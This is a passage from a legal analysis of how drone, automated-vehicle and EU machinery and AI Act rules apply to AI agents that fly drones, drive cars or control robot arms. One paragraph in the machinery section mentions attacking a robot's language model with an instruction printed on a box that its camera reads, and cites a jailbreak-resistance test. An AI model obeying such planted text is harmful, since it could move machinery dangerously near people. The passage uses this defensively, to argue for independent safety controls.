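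This test of autonomy depends on whether a remote pilot can intervene, however capable the software is. An agent might plan a whole flight, avoid a crane and choose where to land, but the operation would not be autonomous if a remote pilot could have stepped in. An operation flown by a simple program on a fixed route would be autonomous if nobody could. Regulators therefore don't have to measure the machine's own autonomy, which people writing definitions of robots have struggled to do.

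In the EU, a drone operator's duties depend on whether the drone is autonomous. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance excludes autonomous drones from that category. Their operators must normally assess the risks and obtain authorisation from the national aviation authority. For an authorised autonomous flight, the operator does not have to name a remote pilot but must properly allocate the pilot's tasks for every phase of the flight. A software agent could perform some of those tasks, but the operator, a person or company, would still be responsible for them.

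### Part 108: commands instead of controls

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different arrangement, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA had not done so as of 3 December and that the text had been under White House review since 10 July.

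Part 107 lets a pilot use automation, while the proposed Part 108 treats it as the normal way to fly. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) explains that staff would give high-level commands to automated systems rather than steer the aircraft. It also reports that many operators objected, arguing that the proposal effectively rules out manual flying, which would remove a human safeguard and prevent businesses that rely on skilled pilots from flying.

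An agent that turns "inspect the power line" into waypoints would fit this design fairly well, but it could not fill the human roles. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a certificated operator, which runs larger or riskier operations, would need an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate, but both could require a security check that may include fingerprints and immigration status, which assumes a human being.

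Most of the proposed duties fall on the operator. It would have to:

- get FAA approval for the area where it flies;
- protect its networks from unauthorised access;
- keep a record of each flight, including the staff assigned to it;
- report any loss of control, and any operation that causes more than $500 in property damage.

The proposal would directly regulate one kind of software supplier, companies that provide data services to keep drones apart from other aircraft. These companies would need FAA approval and would have to keep records of software revisions. Such records would be just as useful for an agent that chooses the route, since an investigator would want to know which model was running. But a company that supplies only the agent does not clearly provide that kind of service, so the operator would probably need a contract that gives it access to the records.

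### "Film my roof"

Suppose a homeowner connects their small camera drone to the agent and types "film my roof so I can look for broken tiles". The FAA does not regard a roof inspection as recreational flying, so Part 107 applies instead of the lighter rules for hobbyists.

The homeowner is very likely an operator. FAA regulations define operating an aircraft to include causing or authorising its use, and the homeowner's request does at least one of those. The company that runs the agent may also have caused the flight, though the phrase is old and was not written with software services in mind. If neither the homeowner nor anyone else present has a remote pilot certificate, the flight is unlawful even if the agent flies well.

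The flight can be lawful if a certificated pilot is in the garden. The pilot must check before take-off that the system is in a condition for safe operation. If the agent is an associated element, that check should include it. A pilot can inspect the propellers and test the radio link, but no pre-flight inspection will show that the model has identified the right roof. The pilot must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, including the homeowner's own roof.

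In the EU, the homeowner is the operator. They must normally register because the drone carries a camera, and they must make sure the remote pilot is competent. The table compares this flight with other ways of using the agent.

| What the agent does | United States | European Union | Who carries the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies while a qualified pilot watches and can override it | Allowed under Part 107 | Not autonomous; the open category may be available | The remote pilot and the operator |
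| Flies with nobody able to intervene | Breaches Part 107 | Autonomous; normally needs authorisation | The operator |
| Assigns and sends out drones in a company's fleet | Probably an associated element | Control equipment, if necessary for safe operation | The fleet's operator |
| Orders a delivery that arrives by drone | Outside the system | Outside the system | The delivery company |

The last row describes the buying agent, which picks a product and enters an address. A delivery company then decides whether to fly, by what route and with which aircraft. The order causes a flight only in the loose sense that buying an airline ticket does, and nobody treats passengers as operators of the plane. The order is not a component that controls the drone, and the drone can fly safely without it.

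An agent that dispatches a delivery company's drones may use the same model as the buying agent and receive the same address. It falls under drone law because its output goes to the aircraft without a separate operator deciding on the flight. If the buying agent enters the wrong address and the parcel damages a neighbour's greenhouse, the proposed Part 108 would require the delivery company to report the damage but would place no duty on the buying agent's developer.

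## Does automated-vehicle law cover a software agent that drives or directs a car?

Automated-vehicle law generally covers an agent that steers and brakes a car, but not one that only tells the car where to go. The British definition applies even if the agent runs on a distant server. Unlike drone law, which does not let software take the pilot's place, some of these laws let software take the driver's place, but the duties still fall on people and companies.

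### The British definition

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which applies in Great Britain, is built around a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if someone designed or adapted it so that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when two things are true:

- Equipment of the vehicle, and not an individual, controls it.
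- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

Only a road vehicle can pass this test, so the agent cannot pass it alone. The agent can come under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* only as the vehicle's equipment. Section 44 defines equipment to include "software, and any electronic equipment outside the vehicle", as long as it interacts with equipment in the vehicle.

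The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give the example of a computer and its software that receive input from sensors, process it and control the steering and brakes. This example follows a sense-process-act pattern, but the Act itself does not list those steps. The notes add that the equipment may be outside the vehicle, such as in connected infrastructure. The notes are not part of the Act, but they match its text on this point.

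In the car-driving example from the six test cases, the car's cameras send images to a server, the model outputs a command, and a small program in the car carries it out. The agent is software, and the server is electronic equipment outside the vehicle. Both interact with equipment in the car by receiving images from it and sending it commands. If nobody is steering or standing by to intervene, the car is travelling autonomously and the agent is part of the equipment that controls it.

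Section 44 requires only interaction, whereas the drone definitions depend on whether the agent is necessary for safe operation. An agent can therefore qualify under section 44 even if the car also works without it or the developer built the model for general use.

### What counts as control

Interaction is an easy standard to meet, since even a phone that plays music through the car's speakers interacts with equipment in the car. Section 1(6) narrows the scope by defining control as control of the *motion* of the vehicle.

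An agent that only enters a destination does not control motion in this sense, any more than a taxi passenger does. The explanatory notes support this reading, since they describe a person who hands over to a self-driving feature as no longer controlling the vehicle "through steering, accelerating or braking". That person might well still choose the destination.

A harder case is an agent that chooses the car's manoeuvres but leaves the steering to faster software. A developer would probably divide the work this way because a large language model may need a second or more to respond, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 13 metres every second. The agent might decide when to overtake a parked van, and therefore when the car moves into the path of oncoming traffic. The Act does not address this arrangement directly, but the better reading seems to be that the agent controls the car's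 motion. Otherwise, a company could take its model outside the definition by putting a simple steering program between the model and the wheels.

The second condition refers to monitoring by an individual, so a car driven by one AI system and watched by another is still travelling autonomously. It is not travelling autonomously if the owner watches through a phone, ready to press a stop button.

Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible, even while software does the driving. Under section 1, those cars are therefore not travelling autonomously, however well the software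 drives.

A car is not autonomous when a human drives it remotely. The Law Commission (2023), which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, treats remote driving as a separate subject with its own problems. If a person and a software agent sent identical steering commands over the same link, only the agent's would count as automation.

### From definition to duty

Once a vehicle passes the self-driving test, the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, *may* authorise it. Most of the Act's duties depend on that authorisation, and passing the test does not create any by itself.

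Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The definition does not limit the role to carmakers, so a company that builds a driving agent could take it on. If a supplier replaced the underlying model, the entity would have to make sure the car still drove safely and legally.

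For journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for driving, the government can also require a licensed operator, whose job is to detect and respond to problems. The minister can demand information from both bodies, and the Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is misleading.

Many driving offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, which is a difficulty for any law on software drivers. Under the Act, an authorised vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with an individual in control. Section 44 assumes that nothing can be proved about that imaginary individual's state of mind, so an inspector does not have to work out what a language model driving the car intended. The minister can suspend the authorisation or impose penalties on the company.

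If a hobbyist connects the agent to an old hatchback and sends it to the shops, the car meets the first part of the test because it has been adapted. It would probably fail the second part, because nobody has shown that the agent drives safely. In any case, the car has no authorisation, so it has no authorised entity or licensed operator. The scheme's duties apply to companies that seek approval and not to the hobbyist, although the hobbyist's car is probably more dangerous than theirs.

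Ordinary road traffic law still applies to the hobbyist. The Act protects a person in the car from prosecution for how it drives only while an authorised feature is engaged, so the hobbyist could not rely on this.

Two less prominent provisions apply to software more directly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, both took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 55 extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism to equipment for autonomous control and the software stored in it. Section 56 changes the rules on defective or unsuitable parts so that a "vehicle part" includes software and "fitting" a part includes making software interact with a vehicle. Someone who connects an unsafe driving agent to a car, even without installing any hardware, may therefore have fitted an unsuitable part.

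### What is in force in Britain

Much of the rest was not yet in force in mid-2026, when the official text still marked Part 1, which contains the self-driving test and the definition of equipment, as prospective. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) report in *Implementing the umbrella scheme for AVs on public roads* that the government aims to implement the Act in 2027. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes a consultation on the draft statement that ran until 9 September 2026. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles would have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

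Most of Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026. A permit exempts its holder from taxi, private hire and bus legislation within the permitted area. The national government grants permits, but those for London also need Transport for London's consent. Popa found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process by early September. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched in Europe.

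From 7 January 2027, it is an offence for a business to use words such as "driverless" or "self-driving" in marketing to British end users unless the government has listed or authorised the vehicle. It is also an offence for a business to communicate anything likely to make people think that an unapproved vehicle can safely drive itself. According to the Department for Transport, a company can commit these offences from anywhere in the world if it should expect the message to reach users in Great Britain. An agent developer abroad that advertised "turn your car into a chauffeur" could therefore be prosecuted, even though it owes no duty under the authorisation scheme.

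An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* explains that the Act makes insurers strictly liable for damage that an automated vehicle causes while "driving itself", and lets them recover the money from whoever was at fault. A vehicle drives itself when no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. That wording does not mention equipment, so it does not matter where the software is located. However, the Act covers only vehicles on a government list. Goudkamp points out that even a car that can clearly drive itself is not an "automated vehicle" until it is listed, so the hobbyist's hatchback is outside this scheme too.

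### The engineers' definition

American automated-vehicle law mostly borrows its definitions from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard usually called J3016. It is published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, and sets no safety requirements.

J3016 defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that are "collectively capable" of performing the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or the horn. It excludes what SAE calls strategic functions, such as scheduling a trip and selecting destinations and waypoints.

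The definition covers hardware and software *collectively*, so the agent, the car's cameras and the program that turns the wheel together make up the system. The agent does not have to do everything itself, and the definition does not specify where any of these parts must be located.

The standard is more explicit than the British Act about an agent that chooses manoeuvres, because it includes planning them in the driving task. A car agent that picks waypoints is outside that task, whereas under drone law an agent that sends waypoints is probably part of the regulated aircraft system. The practical reason for this difference is that a drone in open air has little to do between waypoints except fly straight, while a car has to deal with junctions, cyclists and other drivers.

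J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the system and the human share the work:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn or brake briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in set conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
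| 4 | Also brings the car to a safe stop without help, in set conditions | Need not take over |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Need not take over |

Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on what the human does. A driver who neglects to supervise a Level 1 system is still the driver, and the system is still Level 1. The British test of autonomy differs because it depends partly on whether someone is actually monitoring the car.

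J3016 does not clearly classify an agent that advises a driving system. It describes "remote assistance" as help from a distant human when a car meets something it cannot handle. In one of its examples, a car stops for a large object, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. An AI agent doing the same job would not be providing remote assistance, because the definition requires a human. The agent is probably best treated as part of the driving system, since it does some of the object recognition that the driving task includes. If it mistakes a concrete block for a bag, the car will hit the block.

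### Nevada's first attempt, and the states that followed

Nevada passed the first American statute on autonomous vehicles in 2011, before SAE published its levels of driving automation. The statute defined an autonomous vehicle as a motor vehicle that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without active intervention by a human operator. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine to duplicate or mimic human behaviour.

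This definition required specific components as well as a function, so it would have excluded a car that drove itself using laser scanners and a stored map but no satellite positioning. It set no minimum duration or difficulty for "drive itself", so a car that parked itself might have qualified if it had the listed parts. A language-model agent would easily have met the artificial intelligence element, which was imitating human behaviour, because that is roughly what developers train such models to do.

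In 2013 Nevada replaced the list with a functional test, defining "autonomous technology" as technology installed on a motor vehicle that can drive it without a human's active control or monitoring. The new text excluded parking assistance, adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and similar aids, unless they enabled the car to drive without a human. The length of that exclusion suggests the legislature was worried that the old wording might cover ordinary cars already on sale. In 2017 Nevada changed its law again to use SAE's terms and levels.

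Other states adopted SAE's core phrase, with variations that affect how the law treats a remote agent. Florida's definition follows the phrase closely. While the system is engaged, Florida law generally treats the system itself as the vehicle's operator. Texas's 2017 statute covers hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task "when installed on a motor vehicle and engaged", and it made the system's owner the operator under traffic law.

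The word "installed" lets the developer of a cloud agent argue that the model is on a server and nobody has installed it on anything. The argument would be weak if the car needs an onboard program to receive commands, because the statute's test is what the hardware and software can do collectively, and part of that combination is in the car. The British Act rules the argument out, and another legislature could do the same by copying the words about equipment outside the vehicle from section 44.

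### Germany: a supervisor and a safe stop

Germany legislated in two stages. The first, a 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, allowed drivers to hand control to highly or fully automated functions but required them to stay ready to take it back. Someone who activates such a function is still legally the driver, even with their hands off the wheel.

A 2021 amendment allowed cars with no driver at all. A vehicle with an "autonomous driving function" must be able to perform the driving task independently within a defined operating area, and it must have technical equipment the statute specifies in detail. Each vehicle also needs a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes but does not have to watch it continuously. The supervisor must be a natural person, so a software agent could not hold this position, just as it could not be a remote pilot under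 EU drone law.

The equipment requirements in German law include secure radio links. If a link fails, the vehicle must put itself into a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. An agent on a server that worked only through the link could not do this after losing it. German law can therefore accommodate a remote agent, but only if the car has enough software on board to stop safely by itself.

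The manufacturer must assess risks and protect the vehicle's electronics from attack. The vehicle's keeper must maintain it and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. A company that supplied only the agent would not clearly fit either role, and its obligations would probably come from a contract with the manufacturer.

Germany and Britain also rely on type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design against technical standards before sale. The Department for Transport notes that many of these standards come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. The first UN regulation on automated driving, No. 157, took effect in 2021 and covered systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver, originally at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Type approval covers the vehicle and its system together, so the authority would not have tested an agent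 added after sale.

### Software as the driver, and the duty to report crashes

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states mostly regulate who may drive them. Many federal standards refer to a "driver", which the regulations define as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. Google wanted to build a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how the standards would apply.

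NHTSA replied to Google in February 2016 that, for the design Google described, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system, not any of the occupants. The agency reasoned that if no human in the car could drive it, it made more sense to identify the driver as whatever was doing the driving.

The letter only interpreted vehicle standards and did not give software a licence, rights or liability. Google would still have had to certify that the car met every standard, and some standards could not be met by reinterpreting one word. The brake standard, for instance, required a foot control, so braking by software alone would not meet it. NHTSA said Google would need an exemption or a rule change in such cases. The letter's reasoning would still fit an agent that drives a car from a server, since it depends on what does the driving and not on where that software runs.

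NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting, issued in 2021, uses SAE's levels. It requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company generally has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For automated driving systems, it must also report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

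The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so returning control to a human two seconds before impact doesn't remove the duty to report. But the order binds the companies that NHTSA has named, so a new agent developer may have no duty to report until the agency adds it, even if its software clearly meets the definition of an automated driving system.

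### Steering, summoning and changing settings

An agent may also summon or send out a car without driving it. If it books a robotaxi through an app, it acts as a buying agent, and the fleet's operator decides which car to send. If it calls the owner's parked car to the front door, it switches on the driving system, which J3016 calls "dispatch" and treats as separate from driving. An agent that dispatches a company's cars is therefore outside the driving system, though one that dispatches a company's drones is probably part of the aircraft system.

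An agent that changes the cabin temperature or the music interacts with the car but does not control its motion. Switching the headlights on or off, by contrast, is part of SAE's driving task, though it does not count as controlling motion under the British Act. Performing that one part of SAE's task does not make the agent an automated driving system. An agent that could change the cruise-control speed would come much closer to driving, even if the developer had listed that tool under "settings".

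| Agent | British Act of 2024 | J3016 and state laws based on it | German law of 2021 | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and brakes from a server | Equipment that controls the vehicle | Part of the driving system; "installed" may cause a dispute in Texas | Possible if the car can stop safely without the link | The authorised entity in Britain; the system's owner or the fleet operator in the US; the manufacturer and keeper in Germany |
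| Summons a car | No control of motion | Booking or dispatch, outside the driving task | Not part of the driving function | The company or person operating the car |
| Changes in-car settings | No control of motion, unless a setting governs speed or steering | Usually outside; lights and horn are part of the task | Usually not part of the driving function | The driver, or the company operating the car |

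## Do machinery rules cover an agent connected to a machine?

Machinery rules usually cover an agent connected to a machine as part of that machine. European law regulates the whole machine and gives most duties to its manufacturer. The agent's developer has direct duties mainly when it sells software meant to keep people safe. A factory that connects an agent to its own robot can also become a manufacturer, even if it built none of the parts.

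### Language models that control robots

General-purpose language models can now control robots, but they do some tasks much better than others. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task ten times in new rooms. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor in all ten attempts. But no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

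Success rates were lower in a test that used real machines and different tasks. A Chinese news article, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports that the robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time on average, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a company that evaluates robot software, ranks two general language models above every system designed specifically to control robots, but says that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

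Specialised models have been used to control robots in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning images and instructions into movement. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model took metal brackets from bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany and sorted them into the order the line needed. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, though Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. One model tracked the overall job while another moved the arms and hands.

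Anthropic had found that earlier language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. This division of work also affects an agent's legal position, because European law treats software that plans a job differently from software that protects people.

### What counts as machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and serves a specific application. Direct human or animal effort does not count as the drive, except in lifting equipment.

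Unlike many definitions of a robot, this one does not mention sensing, processing or autonomy, so it covers both a cement mixer and a humanoid robot. It does not cover the form-filling and buying agents, because they have no physical parts.

An assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application is still machinery, so the maker of a robot arm cannot avoid the rules by leaving the customer to install the program. However, a program without an assembly is not machinery.

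Many industrial arms leave the factory without a gripper or an assigned task. Under the Machinery Regulation, an assembly that cannot yet perform a specific application by itself is "partly completed machinery". Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a more limited declaration, and whoever completes the machine takes on the full duties. A general-purpose agent makes the application harder to define, because the user may ask the arm to do almost anything. A manufacturer would probably describe the application broadly, perhaps as handling objects up to five kilograms, and would then have to assess the risks of everything that description allows.

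The Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances, cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. It therefore doesn't cover the home-device agent's oven or the car, and mostly doesn't cover the drone. People could dispute whether a humanoid robot sold to load dishwashers is a household appliance. Of the six test cases, only the robot-controlling agent clearly comes under these rules.

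### When connecting an agent makes someone a manufacturer

An integrator is a company that combines a machine with other equipment or software. If an integrator builds a packing station from an arm, a gripper and an agent, it is the station's manufacturer, even if it uses the station only in its own warehouse.

Software can also help turn several machines into one. The European Union's definition includes machines arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole". A factory that uses an agent to run an arm, a conveyor and a press together may therefore have made a new machine, and the risk assessment has to cover how the three affect one another.

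Adding an agent to a finished machine makes the integrator a manufacturer only if the change is a "substantial modification". It must meet all of these conditions:

- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The risk calls for new guards or protective devices that would require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

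Suppose a workshop has an arm that moves parts along one route inside a fence. The owner connects an agent that chooses the parts and the route, but the arm still cannot move faster than before or reach past the fence, so this is probably not a substantial modification. The owner then removes a section of the fence so that the arm can hand parts to a worker. The arm now needs a sensor that detects people and a safety controller that responds to it, which makes the workshop a manufacturer. This is true even if the owner never installs the sensor, because the test depends on what the risk requires.

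The workshop would have to assess the risks, document the design, show that the machine meets the safety requirements and attach the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it does. It would also have to keep the documents for ten years and correct, withdraw or recall the machine if it turned out not to comply.

The workshop may struggle to produce some of this evidence. An authority can request the source code or programming logic in the manufacturer's documents if it needs them to check compliance. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as the currently installed software in a form that humans can understand. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, and a hosted model is not installed on the machine. The software between the model and the arm would be more useful to an inspector, because it determines which commands reach the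 arm.

A robot arm maker that advertises a connection for AI agents can hardly claim that it did not foresee customers connecting them. A customer who does so is then less likely to legally become a manufacturer, and the arm maker must consider agents in its risk assessment. A warning in the manual against connecting agents would not necessarily remove that duty, because the assessment must include reasonably foreseeable misuse.

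A non-professional user who substantially modifies a machine for personal use does not become a manufacturer. A hobbyist can therefore connect an agent to a robot arm for personal use without taking on a manufacturer's duties. British law similarly leaves a hobbyist who converts a hatchback outside its authorisation scheme.

### Control systems and behaviour that changes

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the safety requirements for the machine itself. Its section on control systems requires that hardware faults, errors in the control logic and lost wireless connections not lead to a hazardous situation. A related requirement covers remote devices that communicate with the machine. The manufacturer therefore has to design the arm so that a bad command from a distant server, or no command at all, does not injure anyone.

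Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders. An attack on a language model may require only words, such as an instruction printed on a box that the robot's camera reads. Google DeepMind has released a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for an earlier robotics model. One failure in 200 is still too many if an attacker can keep trying, so a manufacturer would need a separate control that blocks dangerous movements whatever the model outputs.

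The rules are stricter for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

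A fence can limit the movement space. The task is harder to limit if anyone can type a new one.

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A developer could argue that a language model does not evolve, because its weights stay the same while people use it. The risk-assessment rule partly supports this argument, since it refers to an intended evolution during the machine's life, which suggests change after sale and not just training beforehand.

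But an agent can change its behaviour without changing its weights. The models in the Artificial Analysis test did this in their scored attempts by using notes and code from their practice runs. An agent with that kind of memory arguably has partially self-evolving behaviour. The argument is much weaker for an agent that starts each job afresh on a fixed version of the model. If the supplier replaces the model, the behaviour also changes, but the machine has not evolved by itself, so the manufacturer would do better to treat the replacement as a modification and test it.

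### Two meanings of "safety component"

If an agent performs a safety function, an outside body may need to assess it, and its developer may become a manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, both EU laws, define "safety component" differently, and the differences matter for agents.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component can be physical or digital, and software counts. It must meet every part of a long test:

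- It is designed or intended to perform a safety function, which means reducing a risk.
- A company places it on the market independently.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

A program sold to detect people near robot arms could meet this test, and the company selling it would then have a manufacturer's duties for it. Software built into a machine at the factory is not a safety component in this sense because it is not sold separately, but the machine's manufacturer must still make it safe.

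The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly. In July 2026, the European Union amended the definition through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It now covers any part of a product or AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or that would create such risks if it failed. The part doesn't have to be sold separately.

The broader definition helps determine whether an AI system is "high-risk", the AI Act's category for systems subject to the heaviest duties. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and that product requires assessment by an outside body. Regulation 2026/1744 added two paragraphs with opposing effects.

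Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. This appears to exclude most agents, since their main purpose is automation, but under Article 6(1b) the exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".

For machinery, the second paragraph could undo most of the first. Almost any program that moves a heavy arm endangers someone if it fails and nothing else stops the arm. So the result depends on whether a lawyer considers the agent alone or together with the machine's other protections. Considering them together seems better, because the agent's failure would not endanger anyone if a separate controller would stop the arm in time, and ignoring that controller would give manufacturers less reason to install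 one. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems may help in borderline cases, but they cannot bind a court.

The definition also covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An automation agent that might wreck a milling machine without hurting anyone could therefore remain excluded.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main system

Regulation 2026/1744 also changed which law contains the AI duties for machines, by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, alongside the product law itself. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B laws, and those laws have to include equivalent requirements of their own.

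The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act.

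Industry argues for the change on the grounds that a manufacturer should not have to prove the same thing under two laws. A company that sells an arm with AI-based person detection must already assess the risk that the arm will hit someone. A second law with its own standards and documents adds cost, and the people who check machines know more about machine injuries than about AI in general. Regulation 2026/1744 accepts much of this argument. Its introductory text refers to possible overlaps, late standards and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

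Elsewhere, the same text describes the AI Act as adding to product laws without duplicating them, which weakens the argument. It also notes that companies could already combine their risk assessments and quality systems under both laws. So the change may save less work than its supporters hope.

The worker-safety objection concerns both timing and content. The AI Act already contained a full set of duties, which would have applied to machinery automatically in August 2028 under the new timetable. Those duties now depend on the Commission writing new rules in time. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements on control systems and self-evolving behaviour will still apply from January 2027, but the additional AI duties will be delayed if the Commission is late.

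The list of rules that the Commission must copy also lacks some protections for workers. It includes duties on companies that supply AI systems but leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers organisations that use them. Article 26 requires employers to assign human oversight to competent people and to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The omission is less serious because general European workplace law still requires employers to assess risks and consult workers. But a worker beside an AI-controlled arm may lose a specific right to be told about the AI, and industry's complaint about double testing does not justify that.

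### The same agent with and without a safety role

A company might use a robot arm to pack bathroom taps, with an AI agent that reads the orders and decides which tap goes into which box. A laser scanner detects anyone who approaches, and a separate certified controller slows the arm and then stops it. The agent has no tool for changing the scanner or the controller.

The arm, gripper and software together are machinery, and the company that assembled them has to include the agent in its risk assessment. The agent is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because nobody intends it to reduce a risk. It probably isn't one under the AI Act either, since the arm will stop for a person even if the agent fails completely. The company can generally assess the station without an outside body.

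That conclusion depends on the separate controls. The scanner can detect a leg, but it cannot detect that the arm has picked up a box cutter left among the taps. If the agent can pick up anything it sees, its mistakes could endanger people in ways the certified controls do not address, and Article 6(1b) might then apply. The company could reduce this problem by limiting the agent to a fixed list of objects and positions.

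Now suppose the company removes the scanner and has the agent watch the camera images and decide when the machine should stop for a person. The model is the same, but it is now a safety component under the AI Act because preventing injury is one of its intended purposes. If the developer sells this function separately, it is probably also a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, although a developer that offers it only as an online service might dispute that it has placed a product on the market.

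An outside body will probably have to assess an agent that serves as a safety system. The European Union requires this for safety systems with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, whether sold separately or built into the machine. An agent whose behaviour does not evolve may still count as a protective device that detects people. A manufacturer can assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised (officially recognised European) standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Probably no such standard covers a language model in this role.

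| Question | Agent only plans the packing | Agent also stops the arm for people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component under the Machinery Regulation? | No | Yes, if sold separately; otherwise part of the machine's safety system |
| Safety component under the AI Act? | Probably not, if the other controls are sufficient | Yes |
| Who assesses it? | Generally the manufacturer | Very likely an outside body |
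| AI duties under the delegated acts? | Probably none | Very likely |

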